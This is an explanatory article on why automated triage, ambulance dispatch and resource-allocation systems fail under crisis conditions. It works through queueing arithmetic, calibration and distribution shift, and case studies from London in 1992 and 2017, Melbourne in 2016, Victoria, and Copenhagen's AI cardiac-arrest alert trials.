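# How automated triage and resource allocation systems fail in crises

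## What do automated triage and allocation systems do, and what changes in a crisis?

Automated triage and allocation systems are software, scores and formulas that help decide who gets help when there is not enough for everyone. *Triage* means sorting people by urgency or expected benefit when not all can get help at once. An *allocation system* decides or recommends who gets a scarce resource, such as an ambulance, a ventilator or a cash payment after a drought. Some are large programs that run a city's ambulance fleet, while others are simple. A score for intensive-care patients may add up six small numbers, one per organ system, and an aid formula may be a single threshold on a rainfall index. Some newer systems use machine learning, in which a program fits its own rule to past cases, but many older ones do not.

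Designers build and test these systems mostly under ordinary conditions. A crisis brings more people in need, fewer staff and worse information, usually at the same time.

### Five steps

Most allocation systems go through the same steps. They take in data, estimate need or benefit, rank the cases, assign the resource until it runs out, and update as things change. Details differ from place to place, but three typical versions look like this:

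| Step | Ambulance dispatch | Ventilator allocation | Automatic drought aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take in data | Caller's answers, location, positions of vehicles | Laboratory results, vital signs | Satellite rainfall readings |
| Estimate | A question script yields a priority code | A score stands in for the chance of survival | A model converts rainfall into expected crop loss |
| Rank | By code, then by time of call | By score or priority group | Districts past a threshold qualify |
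| Assign | Nearest suitable free ambulance | Down the list until no ventilator is left | Set payments from a limited fund |
| Update | Crews report back, new calls join | Staff reassess patients after a set period | The next reading, often the next season |

The limit on capacity matters more than it appears to in the table. Suppose a hospital has K ventilators and a score for every patient. If it serves the K patients with the best scores, the cutoff is the lowest score among them, and it rises as more patients arrive. Someone who would have got a ventilator on Monday may not get one on Thursday with the same score. If the hospital uses a fixed cutoff instead, the same score always qualifies, but more patients may qualify than there are ventilators, and then somebody has to improvise a second rule.

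Automated triage and allocation systems usually rank cases and assign resources by fixed rules. For example, the Institute of Medicine's *Crisis Standards of Care* (2013), a planning toolkit for American emergency services, describes automatically assigning one ambulance for each casualty reported in a 911 call. Ambulance services typically apply such rules through computer-aided dispatch (CAD) software, which logs emergency calls, tracks vehicles and proposes or makes assignments. Most estimates come from scores and question scripts. Machine learning can also produce them, and some hospitals use it to predict which patients will deteriorate.

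US emergency call centres have so far used machine learning mainly to take in data. Carey's *Survey* (2026) reported in December that a poll of 740 emergency communications professionals put the share of 911 centres using, piloting or evaluating AI at 42%. The respondents wanted AI to start with routine work such as transcribing calls, translating and handling non-emergency lines, and they broadly agreed that it will never replace human staff. SecurityInfoWatch's *Survey Finds Two-Thirds of 911 Centers Are Using or Exploring AI* (2026) gives a larger figure from what appears to be the same poll, by the professional association APCO International and the software vendor RapidSOS, presumably because it counts centres that are "exploring" AI. Neither figure is a good guide to how many centres let software judge an emergency.

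Probably few emergency call centres use AI to triage calls. Built In's *What the Future of Human-AI Collaboration Looks Like for Emergency Response* reports that, among centres that had already adopted AI, one in four used it for real-time transcription and 19% for translation, while 10% were piloting automated call triage or virtual assistants. Where AI translates, a mistranslated word can reach the question script as if the caller had said it. Where software handles calls by itself, the callers are mostly people without an emergency. Iowa Public Radio's *How AI is lifting the burden on emergency call centers* (2026) describes short-staffed centres that use AI for such calls. In Jefferson County, Colorado, which adopted its system in December 2022, an AI assistant processes up to 40% of service calls on the administrative line, according to CISA (2025), the US agency for cybersecurity and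 infrastructure. This is still part of triage in a loose sense, since it frees people to answer the emergency line.

### Conventional, contingency and crisis conditions

Emergency planners in the United States divide the strain on a health system into three levels. Under *conventional* conditions, hospitals use their everyday spaces, staff and supplies. *Surge Capacity and Capability*, a review of research on mass-casualty disasters, likens conventional surge to "a busy day". Under *contingency* conditions, a hospital departs from its daily practice but patients still get functionally equivalent care, for example when intensive-care patients stay in a step-down unit. Under *crisis* conditions, equivalent care is no longer possible, and staff give the best care they can with what they have. Crisis standards of care are the official rules for rationing treatment at that point.

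The last step changes the goal of allocation. The Institute of Medicine defines the crisis threshold as the point where allocation strategies begin to "focus on the community rather than the individual". Doctors who have been trying to do the best for each patient now work under rules that aim for the greatest total benefit, and the two goals can conflict. The framework therefore takes the decision away from the treating clinicians. *US Clinicians’ Experiences and Perspectives on Resource Limitation and Patient Care* explains that a specialised triage team takes over, partly to keep the process fair and partly to spare clinicians from rationing care among their own patients.

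Everyone involved needs to know when the level has changed. The toolkit separates *indicators*, which are measurements that predict a change in demand or resources, from *triggers*, which are decision points. In the Institute of Medicine's examples for ambulance services, a rise of more than 20% in calls to dispatch or medical advice lines is a contingency trigger, and so is the loss of 10% or more of the workforce. The crisis triggers are that no ground ambulance is available and that neighbouring services have no more vehicles to lend.

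Once a crisis trigger is met, dispatchers decline to send anyone to calls without evidence of a threat to life. Crews attempt resuscitation only if someone witnessed the cardiac arrest, and an ambulance may go out with a single provider. These rules make *under-triage*, which means rating a case as less urgent than it is, more dangerous. An under-triaged caller who would normally wait longer for an ambulance may not get one at all. *Over-triage*, rating a case as more urgent than it is, also does more harm, because it takes up an ambulance that another caller needs.

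The toolkit's numbers are meant as examples for discussion, and local plans set their own. In California, Kern Public Health's plan lists a sustained rise of 50% to 100% in 911 calls as one of its conditions. One of the plan's upper levels suspends ambulance dispatch unless CPR is already in progress.

The Institute of Medicine distinguishes *scripted* triggers, which frontline staff can act on immediately, from *non-scripted* ones, which need analysis first. A rule that activates the disaster plan for any incident with more than 20 victims is scripted, while declaring an influenza pandemic is non-scripted. Scripted triggers are fast but may commit too many resources or too few. In 2011, one storm system produced a tornado that devastated Joplin, Missouri, and another that hit a neighbourhood of Minneapolis. Joplin appropriately went straight to contingency and crisis responses. In Minneapolis,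 early reports indicated mostly minor injuries, and no hospital or ambulance service activated its disaster plan. A rule that treated every urban tornado as a disaster would have wasted resources there.

### How a backlog builds

The arithmetic of a surge explains why planners care about increases as small as 20%. Let calls arrive at a rate of λ per hour, let the staff handle c per hour, and let λ stay above c for T hours. The backlog at the end is

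B = (λ − c) × T

A centre with ten call-takers who can each handle 12 calls an hour has a capacity c of 120 calls an hour. If 150 calls an hour arrive for two hours, the backlog is (150 − 120) × 2 = 60 calls. The staff clear 120 calls an hour, so someone who joins the queue at that point waits half an hour.

Delays also continue after a surge ends, and they last longer in a centre that normally runs close to capacity. If the centre normally gets 100 calls an hour, its staff can handle only 20 extra calls an hour once arrivals return to normal, so the 60 waiting calls take three more hours to clear. With one fewer call-taker, a 10% loss, capacity falls to 108 calls an hour, the backlog after two hours is 84, and the wait is about 47 minutes. The spare capacity afterwards is only 8 calls an hour, so clearing the queue takes ten and a half hours instead of three.

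The formula assumes that calls arrive at even intervals, but random bunching creates queues well before λ reaches c. It also assumes that a call lasts five minutes in a disaster, as on any other day, and it ignores callers who give up (which shortens the queue) and callers who ring again (which lengthens it).

Call-takers cannot rank a call until they answer it, so in the telephone queue a cardiac arrest waits behind a sprained ankle that was called in first, however good the question script. Ranking helps only in the later queue for ambulances, where the same formula applies with vehicles in place of call-takers. Urgent cases go first in that queue, and nearly all of the delay falls on the cases that the system rated low, including any it rated too low.

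### Two ways for an estimate to be good

Whether a system ranks cases well depends on its estimate, and researchers measure the quality of an estimate in two quite different ways.

*Discrimination* is how well a score ranks patients by risk. It is usually measured by the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). For a score that predicts death, the AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who died was assigned a higher risk than a randomly chosen patient who survived. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. *Calibration* is how closely predicted risks match the rate at which the outcome occurs. If the score is well calibrated, about 20% of patients with a predicted risk of 20% will die.

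Five invented patients are enough to show the difference.

| Patient | Outcome | Predicted risk of death | The same prediction, halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Died | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| B | Survived | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| C | Died | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| D | Survived | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| E | Survived | 0.10 | 0.05 |

Two patients died and three survived, which makes six pairs. The score ranks A above all three survivors. It ranks C above D and E but below B. That is five correct pairs out of six, an AUROC of about 0.83. The predicted risks add up to 2.1 deaths, close to the two that occurred, so on average the predictions are about right. (Five patients are far too few for a serious check of calibration, which would group hundreds of patients by predicted risk.)

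Halving every prediction keeps the order the same, so the AUROC is still 0.83. But the predictions now add up to 1.05 deaths, about half the true number. If the hospital hands out ventilators strictly in order of the score, this changes nothing. If it admits everyone with a predicted risk of at least 0.35 to intensive care, it now admits only A instead of A, B and C. Patient C, who is going to die, stays on the ward. The manager who uses the predictions to decide how many beds to open will open too few. A high AUROC is therefore a reason to trust a system's ranking, but little reason to trust a fixed cutoff or a forecast of demand.

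### Three kinds of distribution shift

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the conditions under which designers built or tested a system and those in which it now operates. To describe what has shifted, we can use x for the information the system has about a case, such as age and symptoms, and y for the outcome that matters, such as whether the person needs a hospital. p(x) describes the mix of incoming cases, p(y) is the overall rate of the outcome, and p(y|x) is the chance of the outcome for cases with a given x. The system's estimate is meant to approximate p(y|x).

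In *covariate shift* the inputs p(x) change while p(y|x) stays the same. In the Institute of Medicine's fictional pandemic scenario, demand on dispatch jumps when the media report that a seven-year-old has died suddenly after a feverish illness. If many of the new callers are parents of children with mild fevers, such calls become much more common, but a child with those symptoms is no more likely to be gravely ill than the week before. An accurate risk estimate therefore remains accurate, though some of the calls may be of kinds that were rare in the system's data. The AUROC can still change because it depends on the mix of cases, and similar, mild cases are harder to rank.

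*Label shift* is a change in the outcome rate p(y), while people with a given condition still present in the same way. Suppose 2% of callers in an ordinary week have pneumonia, and half of them are breathless, as are 10% of all other callers. Of 1,000 callers, 10 are breathless with pneumonia and 98 are breathless without it, so a breathless caller has about a 9% chance of pneumonia. In an influenza wave, the rate of pneumonia rises to 8%. Now 40 callers are breathless with pneumonia and 92 are breathless without it, so the chance is about 30%. A score fitted to ordinary weeks still gives 9%. It is now badly calibrated, but it ranks callers as well as before, because breathless callers are still more likely than others to have pneumonia. This is the easiest kind of shift to repair, though someone has to notice the new rate and recompute the risks.

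*Concept shift* is a change in the relation p(y|x), so that the same facts imply a different risk. The toolkit's earthquake scenario includes people on home ventilators whose backup power will last no more than a few hours. On a normal day, a caller who depends on a ventilator and feels well is a low priority. After the power fails, an identical record describes someone who may die that evening. Adjusting for the overall rate can't fix this, because the error concerns particular people, and both the ranking and the calibration can fail. If the system also recorded whether the caller had mains electricity, the estimate could account for it, and the earthquake would appear as a change in p(x) instead. Apparent concept shift often results from a missing fact like this one, which the designers had no reason to record.

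Real emergencies mix all three changes, but some can be detected sooner than others. A change in the inputs shows up immediately in incoming calls, but staff may not detect a change in p(y|x) until they learn what happened to the patients, and by then the surge may be over.

### Where failure can enter

The estimate is the most obvious weak point, because distribution shift affects it directly. It may also have been inaccurate even before the shift. ASPR TRACIE's *Template*, a hospital planning document from the US health department's preparedness office, now warns against basing allocation mainly on SOFA, the organ-failure score in many ventilator plans, partly because the score predicts poorly.

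A system can make good estimates and still serve the wrong objective. Systems rarely measure need or benefit directly, so they use a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for it. Urgency is a reasonable proxy for benefit while there is enough for everyone, but it can be a poor one under scarcity, since the sickest patient may be the one whom treatment is least likely to save. When many injured people need surgery at once, ASPR TRACIE advises staff to put first the operations that save the most lives for the least time and material. It ranks a quick operation to control an isolated abdominal injury above a complex repair of blood vessels, a distinction that a system sorting only by urgency cannot make.

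The assigning step also depends on an accurate count of what is available. The Institute of Medicine points out that statewide totals may show free beds while particular hospitals are far beyond their normal capacity. The count may also include beds that have no nurse to staff them. In the call-centre example, assuming ten call-takers when nine had come to work more than tripled the recovery time.

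The data feed can fail while everything else works. The Institute of Medicine expects that in a crisis, overwhelmed staff will stop entering data or the entry systems will collapse, and it advises falling back on verbal, paper or estimated reports. An allocation program that needs live data can make little use of these. Wrong information about ambulance locations contributed heavily to the collapse of the London Ambulance Service's dispatch software in 1992. The feed is under some strain even outside crises. NENA's *ICYMI* (2025), which presents a survey by the American 911 association and the technology company Carbyne, reports rising outage rates in the country's emergency call system.

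A *fallback* is the simpler procedure that people use when they have stopped the main system or no longer trust it. An *override* is a human decision that replaces or stops the system's own. Both need people with time, training and the authority to act, and a crisis leaves fewer of them available. In the same 911 survey, burnout had replaced staffing shortages as the top concern. Before COVID-19, hospitals had planned to use triage teams as a fallback. ASPR TRACIE reports that during the worst surges, hospitals had difficulty deciding when to call on these teams, which did not always have the right members. Many clinicians ended up making allocation decisions without clinical or institutional support.

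## Why do ambulance dispatch systems collapse when calls surge?

Dispatch systems collapse when delays create so much extra work that the backlog from a surge doesn't shrink, even once fewer calls are coming in than staff can normally handle. Callers ring again, ambulances go to the wrong place, and staff spend their time correcting errors instead of handling emergencies. The best-documented case is the failure of the London Ambulance Service's computer-aided dispatch system on 26 and 27 October 1992, which happened even though the number of emergencies was not unusual.

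### London, 26 and 27 October 1992

Most of what follows comes from an independent inquiry, South West Thames Regional Health Authority's *Report of the Inquiry Into The London Ambulance Service* (1993). Under the old manual system, a call-taker wrote the details of each call on a form, which a conveyor belt carried across the control room. An allocator for one of three divisions of London then chose an ambulance, using paper records of each vehicle's location and activity.

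The new software was meant to take over most of this work. It applied fixed rules and used no machine learning. Equipment in each ambulance transmitted the vehicle's location, the crew reported their status by pressing buttons on a terminal, and the software proposed the nearest available vehicle. If that vehicle was within 11 minutes of the incident, the call-taker could send it. The design left the decision to an allocator only when no vehicle was close enough. No other British emergency service had tried to automate so much, and London's managers chose to do it in one step.

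The design needed near-perfect information about where vehicles were and whether they were free, and the inquiry found many reasons why this was missing. Radio coverage had black spots, and the channels jammed when crews logged on at the start of a shift. Some crews took a different vehicle from the one they had logged on to. Others forgot to press the buttons during a difficult job, or stopped using them after repeated transmission failures. Until that October, an error in a formula also left every 53rd vehicle in the fleet unidentified.

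Small error rates add up quickly in such a design. Suppose a crew must press four buttons in the course of a job and each press registers correctly 98% of the time. All four register in 0.98⁴, or about 92%, of jobs. London received around 1,500 emergency calls a day, so if each led to one job, more than a hundred jobs a day would leave a wrong record behind. (The 98% and the four presses are invented.)

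A wrong record can also delay later calls. For example, if a crew's last button press is lost in a black spot, the software may list their ambulance as busy when it is free and one mile from a patient. The software then sends a vehicle from four miles away, and the next patient in that vehicle's area has to wait for one from even further away. The inquiry team thought most of the bad assignments came from wrong records like this, although the assignment software also had faults.

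For months before 26 October, staff had been able to repair such errors. In each division, an allocator, a radio operator and a dispatcher worked side by side with printed copies of every call, and they overrode the software's proposals when they knew better. At 7 a.m. that day, managers took away the paper, rearranged the room, separated the allocators from the radio operators, merged the three divisions into one and told staff to use only the software's proposed assignments. Nobody had made a relevant change to the software in the preceding weeks.

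The system coped while the load was light. As incidents built up that morning, so did incorrect records, and South West Thames Regional Health Authority identifies four direct effects of these errors. The software sent several vehicles to one incident, or sent a vehicle that was not the closest. It had fewer vehicles to assign. It put calls back on the waiting list after an ambulance had already dealt with them, because the crew's status had not changed in the expected order. It also produced *exception messages*, which are alerts for problems that the rules can't handle and a person must resolve.

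Each of these slowed the others down. Uncleared exception messages generated more exception messages. The queues slowed the software, which also took longer to find a vehicle when the nearest one was far away. New entries pushed older ones off the top of the screen, so staff easily missed them. At one point somebody cleared the whole exception queue to speed up the system, which probably left more patients without an ambulance.

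Staff had little trust in the software but lacked the means to correct it. Managers had asked for as little voice radio as possible, which helped more of the electronic messages get through. But crews would also have used voice radio to tell the control room that two ambulances were heading for the same address.

The public then began to ring back, and the average time a call rang before anyone answered peaked at around ten minutes on 26 October. The inquiry disagreed with managers, who had blamed heavy demand. The service carried fewer patients than the October average on both days, and calls were only 6% above average after adjusting for the extra repeat calls. Tech Monitor reported at the time that the service had received 600 calls more than its usual 2,300 or so. If the press figure is right, 6% would account for about 140 of the extra calls, and most of the rest were probably people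 asking where their ambulance was.

The government at first accepted the managers' explanation, but in February 1993 the British Health Secretary, Virginia Bottomley, told the House of Commons that her earlier statement about an excessive number of calls was "not strictly accurate" (Hansard, 1993).

### How repeat calls sustain a backlog

The backlog formula from the previous section needs one more term to describe this. Here λ counts only new emergencies, while c is still the hourly capacity and B the backlog. Suppose that a share p of the people waiting ring again each hour, and that a repeat call takes as long to handle as a new one. Repeat calls then use up pB of the capacity, and the backlog changes at the rate

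dB/dt = λ − (c − pB)

The backlog therefore grows whenever B is larger than

B* = (c − λ) / p

Below B*, the queue clears by itself. Above it, the queue grows even though the number of new emergencies is perfectly ordinary.

The call centre in the earlier example can handle 120 calls an hour. It normally receives 100 an hour, but this rises to 150 during the two-hour surge. The outcome depends heavily on how many people ring back.

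| Share ringing again each hour | Backlog after the surge | Tipping point B* | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60 | None | Clears in 3 hours |
| 10% | 66 | 200 | Clears in about 4 hours |
| 25% | 78 | 80 | Clears in about 14½ hours |
| 50% | 103 | 40 | Keeps growing |

To find the share at which this centre tips over, write λₛ for the arrival rate during the surge and T for its length. The backlog at the end of the surge is (λₛ − c)(e^(pT) − 1)/p. Setting this equal to B* gives

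p* = (1/T) × ln(1 + (c − λ)/(λₛ − c)) = ½ × ln(1 + 20/30) ≈ 0.255

If slightly more than a quarter of the waiting callers ring again each hour, a two-hour surge leaves a queue that never clears without help. If half of them ring again each hour, the backlog passes the tipping point of 40 people about an hour into the surge, and after that the queue won't clear on its own even if the surge ends. With one call-taker missing, capacity is 108 calls an hour, and the tipping point at a 25% redial rate falls from 80 people to 32.

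A repeat call that nobody recognises as a duplicate takes up a call-taker's time and also adds a second job to the ambulance queue. Once these repeat calls alone exceed what the service can handle, the queue can grow without any new emergencies. If 25% of the people waiting call again and capacity is 120, this happens when more than 480 people are waiting. London's software was supposed to identify duplicates, but it missed some.

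Exception messages follow the same arithmetic, with unhandled messages in place of waiting callers.

The model is crude, because real callers give up or find their own way to hospital, and many repeat calls are short. If repeat calls take half as long as new ones, the tipping point doubles. But the formula does show that a control room can respond to a surge by adding staff, dealing with repeat calls faster, or giving people less reason to ring again.

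### The crash of 4 November, and the question of deaths

The service went back to its semi-manual arrangement on the afternoon of 27 October, with printed call details and extra call-takers, and this worked reasonably well for a week. Shortly after 2 a.m. on 4 November, the software slowed down and then locked up.

This second failure came from a programming error, not from vehicle records or repeat calls. About three weeks earlier, a programmer had accidentally left in code that used a little of the server's memory each time the system sent out a vehicle and never released it, so the memory eventually ran out. A standby server should have taken over, but its designers had set it up for the paperless system, and nobody had tested it with the printers staff now relied on. Staff listened to the voice recordings to check that they had not lost a call, and switched to paper. Few people were calling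 at that hour, so there was little disruption.

Later accounts often merge the October and November events. *Safety failure* (Anderson, 1998) describes a system that "could not cope with the volume of calls and broke under the strain", but that description fits neither event well. The number of emergencies in October was close to normal, and the inquiry concluded that the computer "did not fail in a technical sense" on those days. The computer did fail in November, but on a night with few calls.

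Anderson also repeats the best-known figure about the case, that the collapse "is believed to have led to the loss of about 20 lives". The figure comes from publicity at the time, when a trade union was also saying that the computer had led directly to deaths. South West Thames Regional Health Authority says that only a coroner's court can determine whether a late ambulance caused a death. Coroners had considered 26 cases since November 1991 and had not blamed the ambulance service in any.

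Bottomley cited this in Parliament and called the claims of lost lives "irresponsible scaremongering". Hansard also records that Richard Ottaway, an MP from her own party, named three constituents who had died after what he considered a totally unacceptable wait. The wife of one had waited eight minutes for an answer to her 999 call.

The coroners' verdicts are weak evidence that nobody died because of the collapse. The 26 cases go back to almost a year before it, so they are not a sample of the patients who waited on those two days. Coroners also examine one death at a time, so they could easily miss a small rise in a large city's death rate. Even less evidence supports the figure of 20. The inquiry established that the delays were severe and caused a lot of distress, but it is unknown how many people, if any, died because of them.

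### London again, New Year's Day 2017

Nearly 25 years later, a different dispatch system at the service went down on the busiest night of the year. London Ambulance Service's *Report on the New Year’s Day 2017 Computer Aided Dispatch system outage* (2017) traces the failure to an upgrade 18 months earlier, which had stopped a database feature called the Recycle Bin from emptying properly. Under the heavy load of New Year's Eve, the process that managed the bin took up all the system's resources, and by half past midnight the software was unusable. In both this failure and the one of 4 November 1992, a small change gradually exhausted a resource that nobody was monitoring.

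This time staff had a fallback they had trained for, a card index with the same triage questions as the software. But the cards were much slower and could not keep up on New Year's Day, when the service regularly gets more than 2,500 calls between midnight and 6 a.m., compared with 700 to 800 on a typical night. Neighbouring ambulance services were also busy and could offer only limited help, so London redirected calls automatically, and other agencies answered 494 of them. The software was running again within 90 minutes. Staff then had to enter the paper records into it while new calls kept arriving, and full recovery took another four hours.

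The service used the same fallback again on 26 April 2017, during planned maintenance that began overnight and overran until 1.30 p.m. There were no measurable delays. Evidently, a fallback that works in a test on a quiet night can still fail when the main system is most likely to break.

One patient died after a delay. The call-taker had coded the call at the second-highest priority, for which the national standard was to respond within eight minutes in 75% of cases, but no ambulance was free. The call-taker stayed on the line and raised the priority when the patient suddenly got worse, and an ambulance arrived 12 minutes later. The reviews identified no other significant harm to patients. An inquest was still pending when the service published its report.

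The main cause here was poor software maintenance. Reviewers found that the service had not regularly tested and maintained the system and lacked IT expertise. Demand was heavy but expected, and the reviewers considered the staffing plan reasonable.

### Melbourne, 21 November 2016

Melbourne's dispatch software kept working on a hot evening in November 2016, when a storm front broke grass pollen into particles small enough to reach deep into people's lungs. Thousands of residents became short of breath within a few hours. The coroner attributed ten deaths to the event (Spanos, 2018, *Finding into Death with Inquest*).

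The Emergency Services Telecommunications Authority (ESTA), which takes emergency calls and dispatches vehicles for the state of Victoria, had expected the storm and rostered extra police call-takers to handle calls about storm damage. Few of ESTA's staff could take more than one kind of call. This was an example of the distribution shift described in the previous section, since the forecast correctly predicted the weather but not the kind of help people would need.

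*Review of response to the thunderstorm asthma event of 21–22 November 2016* (2017), by the state's Inspector-General for Emergency Management, reports that 201 ambulance calls came in between 7.00 and 7.15 p.m., against a forecast of 29. By 8 p.m. more than 150 cases were waiting for an ambulance, and nearly 100 of them were in the category that requires lights and sirens. When two thirds of the queue is urgent, priority codes are little help in deciding whom to help first. Dispatchers normally read the notes attached to each case, but they had stopped doing so and were going by the code alone.

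The list of waiting cases in the dispatch software had grown too long for one screen. An employee with seven years' experience, including during the deadly bushfires of 2009, said this had never happened before.

ESTA had a plan for surges but did not activate it. Spanos explains that the plan dated from those bushfires and was tied to types of event, such as a severe fire or storm, that planners expected to create more work for the police, the fire brigade and the state emergency service. It did not provide for a health emergency. Staff took many of the planned steps anyway and had nearly doubled the number of ambulance call-takers by the second hour, partly by luck, because the surge coincided with a change of shift. ESTA later rewrote the plan so that a spike in calls can activate it even when nobody knows the cause.

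Two fixed rules made the shortage worse. One required call-takers to stay on the line with certain urgent patients, and some calls lasted more than half an hour. ESTA had a script for ending calls early but no approval to use it, and it would probably not have applied to people who were struggling to breathe. The other rule required call-takers to end urgent calls by saying "the ambulance is on its way". That evening, unlike on a normal day, this was often false, but call-takers were not allowed to say anything else or estimate an arrival time. The family of Hope Carnevali, who died at home aged 20, complained that a call-taker had repeatedly told them this when no ambulance was coming.

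A false assurance like this takes away callers' chance to make other plans and gives them a reason to ring back when nothing arrives, which raises p in the model above. The replacement wording is "Help is being arranged", and a separate script for surges now tells callers about the shortage and suggests finding other medical help if they can. ESTA expects these changes to reduce repeat calls.

Melbourne's dispatch system did not collapse as London's had. By 9.30 p.m. only 40 cases were waiting, none of them in the most urgent category. New calls had fallen, the ambulance service had deployed 79 additional resources, and firefighters and police took some of the cases. Many patients also made their own way to emergency departments, where only about a quarter of arrivals that day came by ambulance, the usual proportion.

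People were still making the assignments, which may have helped. Melbourne's records had errors too. Omar Moujalled, 18, was the first to die. The dispatch software recorded the first ambulance reaching him at 7.01 p.m., but the ambulance service's own records show 6.46. An automatic allocator using the software's time would have treated that crew as still on the road for 15 minutes after it arrived.

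Unplanned demand was the main cause in Melbourne. Between 8 and 9 p.m., ESTA had 12 more call-takers than scheduled but would have needed 30 more to meet its target for answering calls. No service keeps that many people idle in case of a storm. After the storm, the government promised a system to monitor emergency demand in real time and give earlier warning, as part of a package worth 15.56 million Australian dollars (Inspector-General for Emergency Management, 2017).

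### Victoria's call delays, 2021 and 2022

Five years later, the same authority was slow to answer calls for months. The New Daily (2023) reports that in the year to mid-2022, Victoria answered 65.6% of ambulance calls within ten seconds, down from 88.9% the year before. The delays began after the state relaxed its COVID-19 restrictions in October 2021, and performance fell to record lows during the first Omicron wave in January 2022.

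Rising demand alone is not a convincing explanation. Every Australian state and territory got slower that year, but none of the others fell below 85%. The government later committed 333 million Australian dollars to recruit and train almost 400 more call-takers, which suggests that it also considered capacity the main problem. A staff shortage therefore seems the best short explanation, although other states may have had milder surges. The measures that helped in 2016, such as overtime and cancelled breaks, can work for one evening but cannot be sustained for a whole summer.

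The Inspector-General for Emergency Management's *Review of Victoria's emergency ambulance call answer performance* (2022) found no fault with the call-takers, but made 42 findings about missed opportunities and failings in the wider system. The New Daily mentions a report that linked 33 deaths to the delays. As in London, this link does not establish that the delays caused the deaths. The Inspector-General left it to the coroner to determine whether a delay contributed to any particular death.

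### Were these just ordinary IT and staffing failures?

These failures arguably have little to do with AI. London's 1992 system assigned ambulances without machine learning, and the inquiry into its failure listed basic mistakes in buying software. Managers accepted the lowest tender, from a small company with no experience of such systems, and set a deadline that most of the bidders had questioned. They went live with 81 known problems, two of them in a category for problems that would severely degrade the service. The 2017 outage came from neglected maintenance, and Victoria needed more call-takers. The remedies would be testing, competent management and money, which is mostly what the reviewers recommended. The 1992 inquiry even considered the principles of the automated system sound and wanted London to try again.

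This is true of 2017, of the crash of 4 November, and of Victoria, where a better allocation rule would have made little difference to callers nobody had answered.

Software bugs are a much less convincing explanation for the failure on 26 and 27 October. The software had had plenty of bugs for months, and the service had coped. On the 26th, people lost the ability to correct the software's records and assignments. This is about as close to a controlled comparison as a real disaster gets, although managers changed several things at once, so nobody can say which mattered most. South West Thames Regional Health Authority concludes that on those days the system "did what it had been designed to do". Even without the bugs, the design would still have depended on accurate records.

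A more capable allocator, such as one that uses machine learning to find the best ambulance for each patient, would still choose badly if it had the wrong ambulance positions. It might be better than the 1992 software at noticing that a vehicle's record is implausible or that two calls describe the same accident, but only if someone built and tested it to do so. The inquiry found no sign that anyone in London had tested the system with a realistic number of wrong locations and lost messages before it went live, although this would have been possible.

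Developers commonly test predictive systems on records of past cases, which can't show the repeat calls that a new system's poor choices would cause. A system could make excellent assignments call by call in such a test and still collapse in use. Finding the tipping point requires a simulation in which callers and crews react to delay, or a gradual introduction with people ready to step in.

Human override also carried risks in the 1992 case. The inquiry observed that regular attempts to second-guess the system would impair its performance. When a station sent a different ambulance from the one the software had chosen, often for a sensible local reason, the software could not easily take in the change. It raised an exception message, and its record of the fleet became slightly less accurate. An override could therefore help one patient but make the next assignment worse. If people are supposed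 to be able to correct an allocation system, it has to treat their corrections as ordinary information.

The inquiry recommended that the next system's software should at first only give allocators reliable information, and later suggest which ambulances to send. Call-takers should act on those suggestions only once everyone had complete confidence in them, and only within limits, such as when the ambulance was less than ten minutes away.

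## How reliable is AI that sorts emergency calls?

AI can pick out some emergencies that dispatchers miss, but there is little evidence that it improves what happens to callers. Most systems in use only make suggestions and leave the decision to a person, as the London inquiry recommended. Unlike London's software, they use machine learning.

### From speech to a prompt on the screen

A call-listening model analyzes an emergency call while the caller and dispatcher are talking. The best-studied one comes from the Danish company Corti. Speech recognition turns the audio into text, and a second model, called a classifier, uses the text so far to estimate the probability of a particular condition, such as cardiac arrest. In Copenhagen, the software updated this estimate every second. If the probability exceeds a preset threshold, a message appears on the dispatcher's screen, and the dispatcher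 can act on it or ignore it.

Errors in speech recognition carry over to classification. If the software transcribes "he's not breathing" as "he's now breathing", the classifier has only the incorrect transcript to work from.

The choice of threshold is a trade-off, because a lower one catches more arrests but also raises more false alarms. *Sensitivity* (Se) is the share of real arrests that trigger an alert, and *specificity* (Sp) is the share of other calls that don't. The *positive predictive value* (PPV) is the share of alerts that are right. If π is the share of all calls that concern a cardiac arrest, then

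PPV = (Se × π) / (Se × π + (1 − Sp) × (1 − π))

In Copenhagen π is below 1%, so a false-alarm rate of 2% or 3% is enough to make most alerts wrong.

### The Copenhagen studies

In *Machine learning as a supportive tool to recognize cardiac arrest* (2019), Blomberg, Folke and colleagues ran Corti's model on recordings of 108,607 emergency calls from 2014. Of these, 918 concerned a cardiac arrest that the dispatcher had a chance to recognise. In a later trial on live calls, the model did about as well as it had on the recordings.

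| | Model, 2014 recordings | Dispatchers, 2014 | Model, live 2018–19 | Dispatchers, live 2018–19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 84.1% | 72.5% | 85.0% | 77.5% |
| Specificity | 97.3% | 98.8% | 97.4% | 99.6% |
| Positive predictive value | 20.9% | 33.0% | 17.8% | 55.8% |

The model also recognised arrests faster on the recordings, in a median of 44 seconds compared with 54 for the dispatchers. It missed only 10 arrests that the dispatchers had caught. It caught 117 that they had missed, but this was fewer than half of the arrests they missed.

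*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reports a trial that ran from September 2018 to December 2019. Whenever a machine-learning model flagged a suspected cardiac arrest, a program decided at random whether the dispatcher would see the alert. Dispatchers recognised 93.1% of the 318 confirmed arrests for which they saw an alert and 90.5% of the 336 for which the alert was hidden, a difference that was not statistically significant. Recognition took about 1.7 minutes in both groups. The share of callers who received CPR instructions was also similar, at 64.8% with the alert shown and 61.9% with it hidden.

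These results don't rule out a modest benefit. The researchers planned the trial around a difference of ten percentage points, and given their results, the true effect could plausibly range from two points worse to seven points better. The same dispatchers also handled both groups of calls, so what they learned from visible alerts may have helped them when the alerts were hidden.

### Why a more sensitive model changed so little

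The alerts mostly came on calls where the dispatcher was about to recognise the cardiac arrest anyway. Without seeing an alert, dispatchers recognised 90.5% of the arrests that the model had flagged, compared with 77.5% of all arrests. Showing them the alerts could therefore have raised recognition of flagged arrests by at most 9.5 percentage points. When dispatchers recognised a flagged arrest, they typically did so about 20 seconds after the alert, whether or not they could see it.

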